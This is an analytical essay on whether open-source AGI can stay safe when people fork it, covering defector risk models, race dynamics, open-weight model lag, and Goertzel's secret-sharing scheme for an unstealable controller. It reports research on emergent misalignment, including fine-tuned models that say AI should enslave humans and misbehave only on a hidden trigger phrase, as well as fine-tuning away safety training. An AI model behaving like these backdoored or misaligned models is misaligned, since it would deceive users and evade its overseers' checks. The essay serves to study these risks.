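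Norms may have more influence on people who mean well. Members of the deepfake project worried that users who never visited the forum might not think about how their videos could harm the people in them. Similarly, a developer who forks an AGI project without understanding its safeguards might welcome a clear explanation of why they are there. Instructions, sensible default settings and a friendly place to ask questions would all make a careless mistake less likely, provided the developer wants to get it right.

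## Whether one defector or careless copy defeats the measures

Critics of open-source AGI think people who alter their own copies could defeat all nine measures at once. Some fear a defector, who takes the shared work and knowingly drops its safeguards or aims. Others worry about a careless copy, a fork whose makers weaken the safeguards through haste or ignorance.

The objection has four premises:

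1. People outside the community can copy the system and run it.
2. At least one of them will drop or weaken its safeguards.
3. The altered copy will be capable enough to do great harm.
4. Nobody else will be able to stop it in time.

If all four premises are true, it hardly matters how friendly the original system is. Anyone defending the measures has to reject a premise or show that closed development is no safer.

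A critic on an online forum argued in 2010 that published code lets people launch an AGI as well as inspect it, so many groups would decide separately whether it was safe enough, and "the hastiest party's AGI wins". Another participant replied that shared code spreads power, which makes it harder for a disreputable organisation to get far ahead. The critic thought this would work only under four conditions, with these probabilities: no AGI ever takes off suddenly (40 per cent), nobody combines the public code with secret improvements (20 per cent), rival AIs stay in a stable balance of power (5 per cent), and nobody can make an AGI more powerful by making its goals less stable (50 per cent). If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. The probabilities are guesses, but they show that the critic doubted the balance of power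 most.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) sorted proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI into measures for society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and internal designs that make an AGI safe. They thought the most promising long-term approaches were value learning and human-like architectures, which are both internal designs. But they also noted that an AGI could be cheap to copy even if it was expensive to develop. Much of Goertzel and Pitt's list consists of internal designs, which protect people only from systems that still have them.

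In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) describes a future in which very many people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long. In a related scenario, somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe ones that soon follow. This is more troubling for Goertzel and Pitt's proposal, because their measures could succeed completely with the first AGI and people would still be in danger.

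### How small chances add up

The formula for readers finding a flaw also applies to people holding copies. If each of n holders independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Publishing the code increases the number of readers and the number of holders together.

| Chance that each holder goes wrong | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
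| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | Over 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A measure that halves each holder's risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent greatly reduces the total risk with 100 holders but barely changes it with 1,000. With a million holders, keeping the total risk down to 10 per cent would require each holder's risk to be about one in ten million. Nobody has evidence that better teaching or clearer goals could bring the risk anywhere near that low.

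Defectors and careless users also respond to different measures. Suppose each of 1,000 holders has a 1 per cent chance of making a careless mistake and a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting. Good default settings and clear instructions might eliminate the careless mistakes, but the chance of at least one defector would still be 63 per cent.

These figures are alarming partly because "going wrong" could mean anything from a rude chatbot to a catastrophe. Let h be the chance that an altered copy does great harm before anyone stops it. The chance of at least one such disaster is then

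1 − (1 − p × h)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 holders has a 1 per cent chance (p) of dropping the safeguards, and each resulting copy has a 1 per cent chance (h) of causing disaster, the overall chance of disaster is about 10 per cent, even though a bad copy is almost certain to exist. The calculation strongly supports the claim that somebody will drop the safeguards, but not that disaster will follow, which depends on how much the copy can do and how well other people can respond.

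### What copies inherit

The calculation assumes that holders fail independently, so one holder's failure doesn't change the odds that others will fail. Copies of the same program don't fit this assumption well because they share the same default goals, training and hidden faults.

If 100 holders all run the system exactly as they received it, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance of a fault in its default goals, each holder still has a 1 per cent risk. The chance of at least one failure is 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the holders' risks were independent, but all 100 copies would fail together. The average number of failures is one in either case. If half of each holder's risk comes from the shared defaults and half from their own mistakes, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 per cent.

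Shared defaults help the biasing measures, because most people don't change the settings of software that works. Holders who keep the defaults will get whatever the original developers got right, but they will also get any mistakes, and there may then be no sound copies left to help contain the faulty ones. Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that open development might make different laboratories' AIs more alike, since the laboratories could reuse one another's code instead of inventing their own, and that AIs built from one template might all have the same flaw.

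Good defaults give little protection against defectors, because defectors change the settings. If they publish the altered copy, their failures can also spread, as the deepfake developers feared would happen with their filter.

### When everybody means well

An altered copy could do damage even if every holder were careful and public-spirited. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, considered a group of altruistic agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects the others. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, because the agent most optimistic about it effectively decides for everyone.

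Suppose ten groups each hold a copy of an AGI that must consult people before modifying itself, and each group considers removing this limit. Removing it would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale, but the groups can only estimate that value. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each group has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the change would do good. If any group can act alone, the chance that at least one removes the limit is about 82 per cent. If the change needed a majority of the ten, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

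The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), recommends a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. An open project could apply this principle to its official code by requiring broad agreement before anybody removes a safeguard. The people most likely to ignore it would be those outside the community, on whom licences and trust have little effect.

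The principle has critics. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support it. Dissidents and whistle-blowers also act without the group's consent, and many people are grateful to them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem doesn't affect every agent, since people who know that they might be wrong can allow for it. In the example, each group could insist on an estimate above 1.5 before acting, which would cut the chance of a harmful change from 82 per cent to about 6 per cent but would also block some good changes. To choose the right threshold, a group needs to know roughly how many others are making the same decision, which nobody in an open project knows.

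### How a race affects safety

The curse arises even when nobody is competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study what happens when several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

In the model, n teams each have a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and choose a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity e between 0 (they don't mind who wins) and 1 (they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster).

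When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to a rival that is equally careful. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n that the team would have won anyway. The teams reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its own safety level, when the benefit equals the cost:

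s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if μ is at least as large as e × n. With μ at 1, it works out as follows:

| Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67 per cent when teams also know each other's. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks to catch up. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

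Publishing an AGI's code would let more teams enter, reveal how far the project had got, and narrow the differences in capability, which lowers μ. In this model, all of these usually make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity. In the formula above, only the product e × n matters, so if publication multiplies the number of teams by five, enmity has to fall to a fifth to keep the risk the same.

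Much therefore depends on whether people join the open project or fork it. In the model, a hundred groups working on one shared system count as a single team with nobody to race against, while a hundred forks count as a hundred teams. The model is too simple to predict actual probabilities, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, but it shows why keeping contributors together matters for safety.

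### Which kinds of openness help

Bostrom argued in his 2017 paper that a project can be open about some matters and closed about others. He judged each kind of openness mainly by its effect on two problems: getting an advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

| What the project shares | Bostrom's tentative view |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, as long as little else leaks out with them |
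| Values, goals and how the project governs itself | Generally good, because it builds trust and helps projects with widely attractive goals |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Source code and scientific results | Risky near the end, because it leaves the leader less time to be careful |

His main worry about code was that a careful leader could no longer pause without being overtaken. He gave the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A team with a two-year lead can wait for it, but a team with dozens of close rivals would lose the lead to somebody less careful. The same goes for a mechanism that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

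Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. He suggested that outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether their system is safe than about whether it works. Rivals who expect to share in AGI's benefits have less reason to rush. Publishing code early does little harm if it would have spread anyway by the time AGI was close. A project could therefore start open and close later, but its promise to share the benefits would be less credible because everyone would know it could stop sharing.

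Goertzel and Pitt asked whether a meaningful compromise exists between open and closed development. Bostrom's analysis suggests one, which is to publish the project's goals, safety research and rules but withhold the code. This would keep much of the value of readable goals and shared ethics research. Hibbard would probably object, rightly, that outsiders can't check published goals against secret code. The project would therefore need trusted inspectors, which would bring back the self-appointed elites that Goertzel and Pitt disliked.

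### Would secrecy keep copies from defectors?

Goertzel and Pitt answered the premise about copying by arguing that closed projects also lose control of their work, through theft, subversion or a disloyal member. The formula for holders also applies to employees. If a laboratory has 50 people who could steal its system, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one theft is about 5 per cent in a year and 39 per cent in ten years.

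Secrecy is far from perfect, but theft usually gives the system to one buyer or government, whereas publication gives it to everybody. The risk of theft therefore reduces the advantage of closed development without cancelling it. The argument from theft is strongest for powerful thieves such as hostile states, which may well get the system either way. A lone teenager will probably get it only if somebody publishes it.

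Hibbard accepted that humanity has arguably benefited from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. He thought AI was different because an elite would become more powerful by using a superhuman AI selfishly, whereas it has good reason not to use nuclear weapons, since it would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy. This is a serious argument against trusting whoever holds a secret AGI, but it doesn't address the dangers of a published one.

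In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel granted that any particular AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group than with the public. He thought this would depend on how good the group was, how many clever but malevolent or irresponsible people were around, how much computing power the system needed, and whether the people left out would start a fight over it. If a system needed a billion-dollar data centre to run, few of the people who downloaded it could use it. Hyperon's developers are aiming for a system that many people could run.

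### Who would drop the safeguards?

Goertzel and Pitt offered some reassurance about defectors. Knowledge of many very dangerous technologies is already public, yet the world's many terrorist groups make little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that this is because people who join such groups can seldom turn cutting-edge public knowledge into working systems. They admitted that nobody could say how strong this protection was or how long it would last.

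The need for engineering skill probably gives less protection against misuse of AGI than of any other published technology, because an AGI could do the hard engineering that a weapon recipe leaves to the reader. Changing an AGI's aims might not require much skill either. In 2023, an anonymous user gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity just by typing it in. People who download the weights of today's open-weight models can often remove the safeguards that developers trained into them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

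Some researchers worry more about careless copies, because so many people fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. When they then asked the model a selected set of eight open questions that weren't about programming, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

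The researchers also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Both behaved normally, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the change. The training plausibly strengthened a general pattern, something like the character of an assistant that deceives its users, which then affected the rest of the model's behavior. In a further experiment, the model gave misaligned answers only when the question contained a particular trigger phrase, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have missed the problem.

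Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of bad data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely restore a misaligned model's behaviour.

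These experiments show that a developer could unintentionally damage a model's values, but not how often this happens. The training sets were almost entirely bad examples, and a company whose data contained a few mistakes would probably see a much weaker effect. The percentages also depend heavily on the questions asked. But a careless developer wouldn't check the data or test the model on subjects outside its intended use. The damage seems fairly easy to repair once somebody notices it.

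Goertzel thought human values would be hard to fake because they form a complicated web. The results suggest that a language model's values are connected in some such way. If so, bad training in one area can affect its values in others, and a good upbringing may be less durable than he hoped.

### How capable would the altered copy be?

Open-source AGI doesn't exist, but the gap between open-weight and closed models shows how quickly powerful AI reaches the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developers published its weights on November 4.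 The gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

Other measurements are broadly similar, but they vary with the subject and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, about the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Earlier in the year, AISI had found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's equivalent of AISI, judged GLM-5.2, one of the models in that study, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

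Some of these figures may make the open models look closer to the closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they hadn't released.

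An altered copy of an open model can do great harm even if it is a few months behind the best closed models, because the harm depends on what the copy can do. If a closed model can do something catastrophic today, and the gap stays the same, anyone with enough computing power will be able to do it with an open model within about a year. The lag does give defenders time to prepare, and AISI recommends that they use it. It is also some evidence against the fear that the hastiest party wins, because so far the leaders have mostly been large companies with closed models.

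### Could careful builders stop it?

Hibbard's main answer to the objection was that others could stop a bad copy. He acknowledged that open-source AI might let malicious and incompetent people build harmful systems. He proposed that benign and competent people outcompete them, and that the "good guy" AIs prevent "bad guy" ones. He expected advanced AI to appear first in liberal democracies, whose governments command more technological resources than any other institution.

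He also expected them to have plenty of time. He thought progress up to human level would be gradual, and that people would get used to talking computers and household robots along the way. Even after the first human-level AI, years or decades might pass before an explosive rise in intelligence, because a brain has to learn intelligent behaviour by interacting with the world.

That last point doesn't apply to copies, because a defector who downloads a trained model gets everything it has learned without having to repeat its education. Hibbard's point about resources is better. If the defector and the government start with the same code, the government can run far more copies on far better machines, and it can improve them in secret. But then the protection comes from wealth and a private lead, which are odd things for an advocate of openness to rely on.

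Superior resources help only if defence is reasonably possible. Bostrom gave the example of a harmful microorganism that is cheap to make and ruinously expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make it, someone would eventually release it, however many of the groups meant well. He also doubted that a large number of competing AIs would keep one another in check for humanity's benefit. He observed that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

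Cybersecurity is the best current test of this question, because attackers and defenders both already use AI. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on Firefox, an open-source browser whose security fixes become public before users receive them. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and repaired these flaws, but users remained vulnerable until the repairs reached their computers.

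However, an attack in a laboratory does not by itself amount to a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisited his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was similarly capable, and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, came soon afterwards. Lambert was nervous about his claim but largely stood by it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that the disruption had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services.

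His evidence suggests that h, the chance that an altered copy does great harm before anyone stops it, is well below one for today's models, but we can't infer much from it about an AGI. Defenders have coped so far because the strongest open models can't reliably carry out every step of a major attack, and because better closed models were available to help with repairs. A more capable copy would weaken the first protection, and if the best AGI were open source, defenders would have no better model to turn to.

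### A better system in more hands

Goertzel's reply in *Transparent AGI* concerns the whole comparison between open and closed development. He argued that the way people develop an AGI affects what kind of AGI they get, so he thought the critics were wrong to ask whether the same AGI is safer in a few hands or in many. In his view, the real choice may be between a system that a closed group owns and a more intelligent, robust and beneficial one that nobody owns.

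He accepted that a malicious group would probably get hold of an open system more easily. But he wanted people to compare that danger with the risk that a well-meaning group's AGI might go wrong, or that one built for narrow purposes, such as profit or national security, might do so. He thought both were more likely with closed development. A closed system could also provoke a harmful reaction from everyone else. People might see a commercial AGI as a tool for manipulating them, and a military one could start an arms race.

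Goertzel suggested that a decision tree might make the comparison clearer, but he didn't draw one. With invented probabilities, and treating the three dangers as mutually exclusive, a very simple version might look like this:

| How things go badly | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious group gets an AGI | 2% | 8% |
| A well-meaning group's AGI goes wrong | 6% | 3% |
| An AGI built for narrow purposes goes wrong | 12% | 4% |
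| Total | 20% | 15% |

In this example, the open system is safer overall, although malicious use is four times as likely. If the chance of malicious use were 15 per cent instead of 8, the open system's total risk would be 22 per cent and the closed one would be safer. So Goertzel was right that the danger from bad actors can't settle the matter alone. He didn't claim to have a conclusive argument for his own side, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

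The table also assumes that only one kind of AGI exists at a time. But companies and armies can privately adapt an open system for their own narrow purposes, so publishing the code may not reduce that danger as much as Goertzel hoped. A selfish group could fork public code and perfect its own version, just as Goertzel said a small, altruistic group could.

Goertzel's argument works best for careless copies. If open development produces a more robust system, people who fork it carelessly will probably inherit most of that robustness. A defector will keep the system's intelligence and deliberately remove the safeguards, so whenever the community makes the system more capable, it also makes the defector more capable. Goertzel's reply would be much stronger if removing the safeguards also made the copy less capable.

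## Making a copy weaker or safer than the original

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wrote mostly about who should be able to see and change an AGI's source code. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, stood by their conclusion that openness does more good than harm, but added that open code was not enough. Modern AI systems get their abilities from large amounts of data as well as from code, and he expected an AGI to learn mostly from its own experience. A company could therefore publish all of its code and still withhold most of what made the system intelligent.

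He was worried then about central control, and his answer was SingularityNET, a project to run AI across a network with no single owner. But the same observation applies to defectors, because if most of a system's ability lies outside its code, someone who copies the code gets much less than the original.

### What a copy would leave behind

By 2026 Goertzel had come to think that the safety of open or closed development depends on seven conditions. They are whether AGI needs huge computers that governments can monitor, whether people can see what it is doing, how fast it improves itself, whether anyone can run a separate copy, whether the whole network stays ahead of such copies, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether the people in charge are well-meaning and competent. He calls the ease of making a separate copy, or "forkability", the crux. He concedes that ordinary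 open weights fail this condition, because anyone can download them, fine-tune away the safety training and run the result.

He wants to run Hyperon on many people's machines, coordinated by ASI:Chain, a blockchain his colleagues are building. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and nobody can secretly alter. The participants would continually update a common model of the world, trade services between their AI agents, and build up reputations. Somebody could copy the code and some of the knowledge, but the copy would lose contact with the rest of the network. For example, if an agent diagnoses rare diseases by consulting 400 specialist agents, a stolen copy would keep its own records but could not consult the specialists.

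This argument is good for services that depend on other people. Someone who copies an online marketplace's software doesn't get its buyers and sellers. The argument is weaker for knowledge, because a doctor who leaves a hospital still remembers how to treat patients, and a copy would likewise keep whatever it had learned before someone took it.

Goertzel also expects a copy to fall further and further behind the whole network, because more participants should give the network a richer model of the world and faster improvement. He offers no measurements to support this, and a defector with enough money could keep training the copy. Today's most capable models come from a few companies, which suggests that money and computing power have so far mattered more than the number of participants.

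Even a growing lead wouldn't keep a copy harmless. In his second essay, Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, sets a stricter condition:

Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W)

Cap(W) is the capability of the whole network, and Fork(W) is the capability of the best system an attacker could extract from it within a given budget and time. The danger line θ is the capability level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe.

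Suppose the danger threshold θ is 60 on an invented scale, the network is at 100, and each copy keeps 40 per cent of the network's capability. A copy is at 40, below θ. When the network reaches 200, a new copy is at 80, which is dangerous even though the network's lead has doubled from 60 points to 120. To keep new copies below θ, the network would then have to limit them to less than 30 per cent of its capability, and that limit would keep falling as the network improved.

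### Cryptographic laterality

Goertzel says he is usually happy for people to fork his work if they make something good with it. He makes an exception for an AGI approaching superintelligence, and proposes "cryptographic laterality" to keep its most valuable part out of any copy.

That part is inference control, which chooses the next step in a chain of reasoning. A system trying to explain a patient's fever could ask about recent travel, compare blood tests, or work out irrelevant facts about thermometers. Computers are good at carrying out each step, but choosing a useful one from the enormous number possible is hard. Goertzel thinks the system must learn how to choose. It would reason slowly and badly at first, record which steps had worked, and use those patterns to choose better ones. It could then combine patterns from biology, finance and other subjects into general ones, which a copy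 that had worked on only one subject would lack.

Since an attacker could simply steal the learned patterns, Goertzel wants to make sure that no machine ever holds them all. A protected step of reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The network stores the control patterns as secret shares, which are pieces of data that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them. Each node, or computer in the network, holds some of the shares.
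2. An agent working on a problem asks the network what to do next.
3. The network works out which group of nodes must take part, based on the knowledge the problem requires.
4. Those nodes calculate the answer together without showing one another their shares.
5. The agent receives one narrow instruction, such as to send a question to a particular node, merge two conclusions, or refuse the task.

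The fourth step uses secure multiparty computation, which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes as a way for several parties to compute a function together without sharing their inputs. The nodes never reassemble the controller, so an attacker has no file to take. Goertzel describes the intelligence as "an event that the network, as a totality, performs".

### A small example of secret sharing

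Ethereum (2014) explained on its blog how to split a secret so that any K of N holders can recover it. The method uses a polynomial of degree K − 1, so if any two of three nodes should be able to recover the secret, the polynomial is a straight line. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each node receives the height at one other point. Any two points determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, each with a different height at zero, so one node cannot work out the secret alone.

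Suppose a controller has two secret weights, 7 for a step's relevance and 5 for its reliability. The first weight lies on the line 7 + 3x and the second on 5 + 2x. The controller must choose between step A, with relevance 2 and reliability 1, and step B, with relevance 1 and reliability 3. Each node does the same arithmetic on its own shares.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Hidden value at x = 0 |
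|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first weight | 10 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| Share of the second weight | 7 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Step A: 2 × first + 1 × second | 27 | 35 | 43 | 19 |
| Step B: 1 × first + 3 × second | 31 | 40 | 49 | 22 |

Nodes 1 and 2 can now combine their results. For step B, the line rises by 9 between them, so its height at zero is 31 − 9 = 22. Step A scores 19 by the same method, so the controller chooses B. Neither node has seen the weights. (Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a single share gives no clue about the secret's size.)

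However, the nodes shouldn't publish both scores. Anyone who knew the relevance and reliability of the two steps could write 2a + b = 19 and a + 3b = 22, and solve for a = 7 and b = 5. So the nodes must also compare the scores in secret and announce only the winner, which takes more elaborate methods and more messages. Even then, an observer learns a little about the weights. Since B won, a + 3b must be greater than 2a + b, so the second weight is more than half the first. A long series of well-chosen questions could narrow down the weights much further.

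### Choosing the group

Goertzel wants the required group to match the knowledge a task needs. A question that combines biology, chemistry, security and ethics might need a minimum number of reputable nodes from each field, along with independent validators and a governance committee, while a simple, low-risk question might need no group.

Nodes that specialise in biology are more likely to recognise a dangerous biological request than nodes picked at random. The reasoning also has to depend on what those nodes know. A log might record 50 nodes taking part when one of them could have reached the conclusion alone, and an attacker would then need to steal only that node's data. Goertzel therefore wants reasoning that fails when enough of the right nodes are missing. He doesn't explain how the network would reliably measure this before it has solved the problem, and a clever attacker would try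 to make a dangerous task look simple.

Suppose the controller needs 6 of 10 nodes, and an attacker captures each node independently with probability q. The chance of capturing at least six is

Σ C(10, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes from ten.

| Chance of capturing each node | One node holds the whole controller | The controller needs 6 of 10 nodes |
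|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 80% | 97% |

If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of compromising each node, splitting the controller makes theft about thirty times less likely. At 50 per cent it helps only slightly, and at 80 per cent it makes theft more likely, because the attacker can miss four nodes and still succeed.

The calculation also assumes that capturing one node doesn't make it easier to capture the next, but all ten would probably run much of the same software. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that let an attacker capture every node at once, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 0.6 to 5.6 per cent. Fake identities are even more damaging. An attacker who secretly ran four of the ten nodes would need to capture only two of the other six, and with a 20 per cent chance of capturing each one, would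 have a 34 per cent chance of success. Goertzel acknowledges that a required group "is no protection if you can manufacture the quorum", so his scheme depends on a reliable system of identity and reputation.

An attacker could also capture nodes one at a time over several years. Goertzel's plan includes resharing, in which the network replaces all the shares with new ones for the same secret. An attacker with five old shares and one new one could not then combine them to recover the secret.

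### What the protection costs

Secure computation is slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that secure computation made small neural networks roughly 50 to 200 times slower, even on a single laptop with no messages to send. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with seven billion parameters. PUMA took about five minutes to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word.

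Goertzel would therefore use secure computation only for the most valuable control decisions. Public knowledge and ordinary reasoning would run at full speed, each node would keep some private data, and a fourth layer would handle audits and human review. If an ordinary step takes a hundredth of a second and a protected one takes a full second, protecting one step in a thousand makes the system about 10 per cent slower, while protecting half the steps makes it about 50 times slower.

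But a thinner protected layer also leaves more for a thief to copy. Goertzel argues that there are many ways to be intelligent, so a network can give up very little capability by choosing the least copyable of the methods that work almost as well as the best. The argument holds if one of those methods is hard to copy, but nobody has yet shown that one is. Such a method would have to protect only a few decisions, so that it runs fast, and everything else would have to be nearly useless without those decisions, so that copying it gains a thief little.

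### What it can't prevent

Goertzel considers imitation "the real remaining attack": somebody could record the network's decisions for a long time and train another system to make similar ones. He proposes limiting the number of questions, looking for suspicious patterns, planting test questions, and changing the controller often enough that an imitation soon goes out of date. These measures would slow an attacker down, but a useful service has to answer many questions, and an attacker could spread theirs over thousands of accounts.

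Secret sharing also doesn't prevent misuse by people who have permission. If the required group of nodes approves a harmful request, the system will carry it out, so the network still needs rules for refusing tasks. The scheme could also fail if a log recorded the controller in readable form. Someone could add such a log by mistake, and an attacker as patient as Jia Tan, who targeted XZ, might add one on purpose.

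The network is also easiest to copy when it is new. It will have learned little about controlling its reasoning, so a copy without that learning will be only slightly worse. A defector who left at that point could use the public code to start a rival network, whose own controller could then learn too.

Goertzel makes the most serious concession in the first essay, where he asks what would happen if an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network were enough for a small group to create a bioweapon. Even a network far ahead of the copy in every other way might be unable to recall a released virus. He replies that secrecy gives no robust protection against this either. That is true, but a network designed to keep copies weak needs a better answer for the harms a weak copy can cause.

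### A controller that nobody can read

The proposal also conflicts with one of Goertzel's main arguments for Hyperon. In the first essay, he says that people can read Hyperon's chains of reasoning and search its knowledge, whereas they have to infer a neural network's goals from its behaviour. His proposal in the second essay would make the most important part of Hyperon's reasoning unreadable to everyone in order to protect it.

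He keeps some of the readability, since most of the reasoning would stay open and auditors would have records of which groups had approved what. They could see each step, but not why the controller had preferred it to the alternatives. A controller that never looked for evidence against its own plans could produce perfectly readable but badly biased reasoning. The readable goals that he and Pitt wanted in 2012 would not reveal that bias.

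The required group could agree to reassemble the controller for inspectors, but someone could steal the complete copy while the inspectors were reading it. Inspectors could instead test the controller by sending it questions. In the experiment with a language model's hidden objective, though, the team restricted to questions was the only one that failed to find it.

### Defectors can start somewhere else

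Goertzel's condition concerns what an attacker could extract from his network. A defector will use the best system available, wherever it comes from. If O is the capability of the best open model elsewhere, the condition for safety becomes

max(Fork(W), O) < θ

If a stolen piece of the network is at 30 and anyone can download an unrelated model at 85, protecting the network hardly affects what the defector can do. This is a serious difficulty because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The scheme would matter a great deal only if the network became far more capable than anything else people could download, as Goertzel hopes it will.

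His current agents are a long way from that. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel writes that OmegaClaw works with a language model and a fairly modest amount of Hyperon's machinery, "without sophisticated inference control". The agents do interesting things without it, which is encouraging for Hyperon, but somebody who copied one today would lose nothing that cryptographic laterality is supposed to protect.

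### Has anyone built such a network?

Goertzel wants a network whose dangerous abilities disappear from any part that somebody can steal, but no working system has shown this property. He describes his mathematics as "just getting started". In 2001 and 2002, he tried to combine distributed computing with strong encryption and concluded that the technology wasn't ready.

Some of the components now exist. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which between 11 and 63 parties ran neural networks on secret shares. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes something closer to a protected controller. Its router picks the most suitable of several models to answer a question, keeps that choice in secret shares, and retrieves the model from an encrypted collection. The router is designed to make private computation faster, so the paper provides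 little evidence about whether a copy without it would be much less capable.

The closest demonstration comes from Pluralis Research, a company that wants many people to train a model together and share the income from it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a neural network into stages and gives each participant only one. An attacker could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the system keeps changing the stages in ways that cancel out across the network.

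In a simplified version with single numbers, the first stage multiplies its output by 5 and the second divides its input by 5, so the two changes cancel out. Later the system adds another factor of 3, so the first stage multiplies by 15 and the second divides by 15. An attacker who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets results that are a third of the correct size. The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers and discards them after use, so the attacker can't easily work out the correction.

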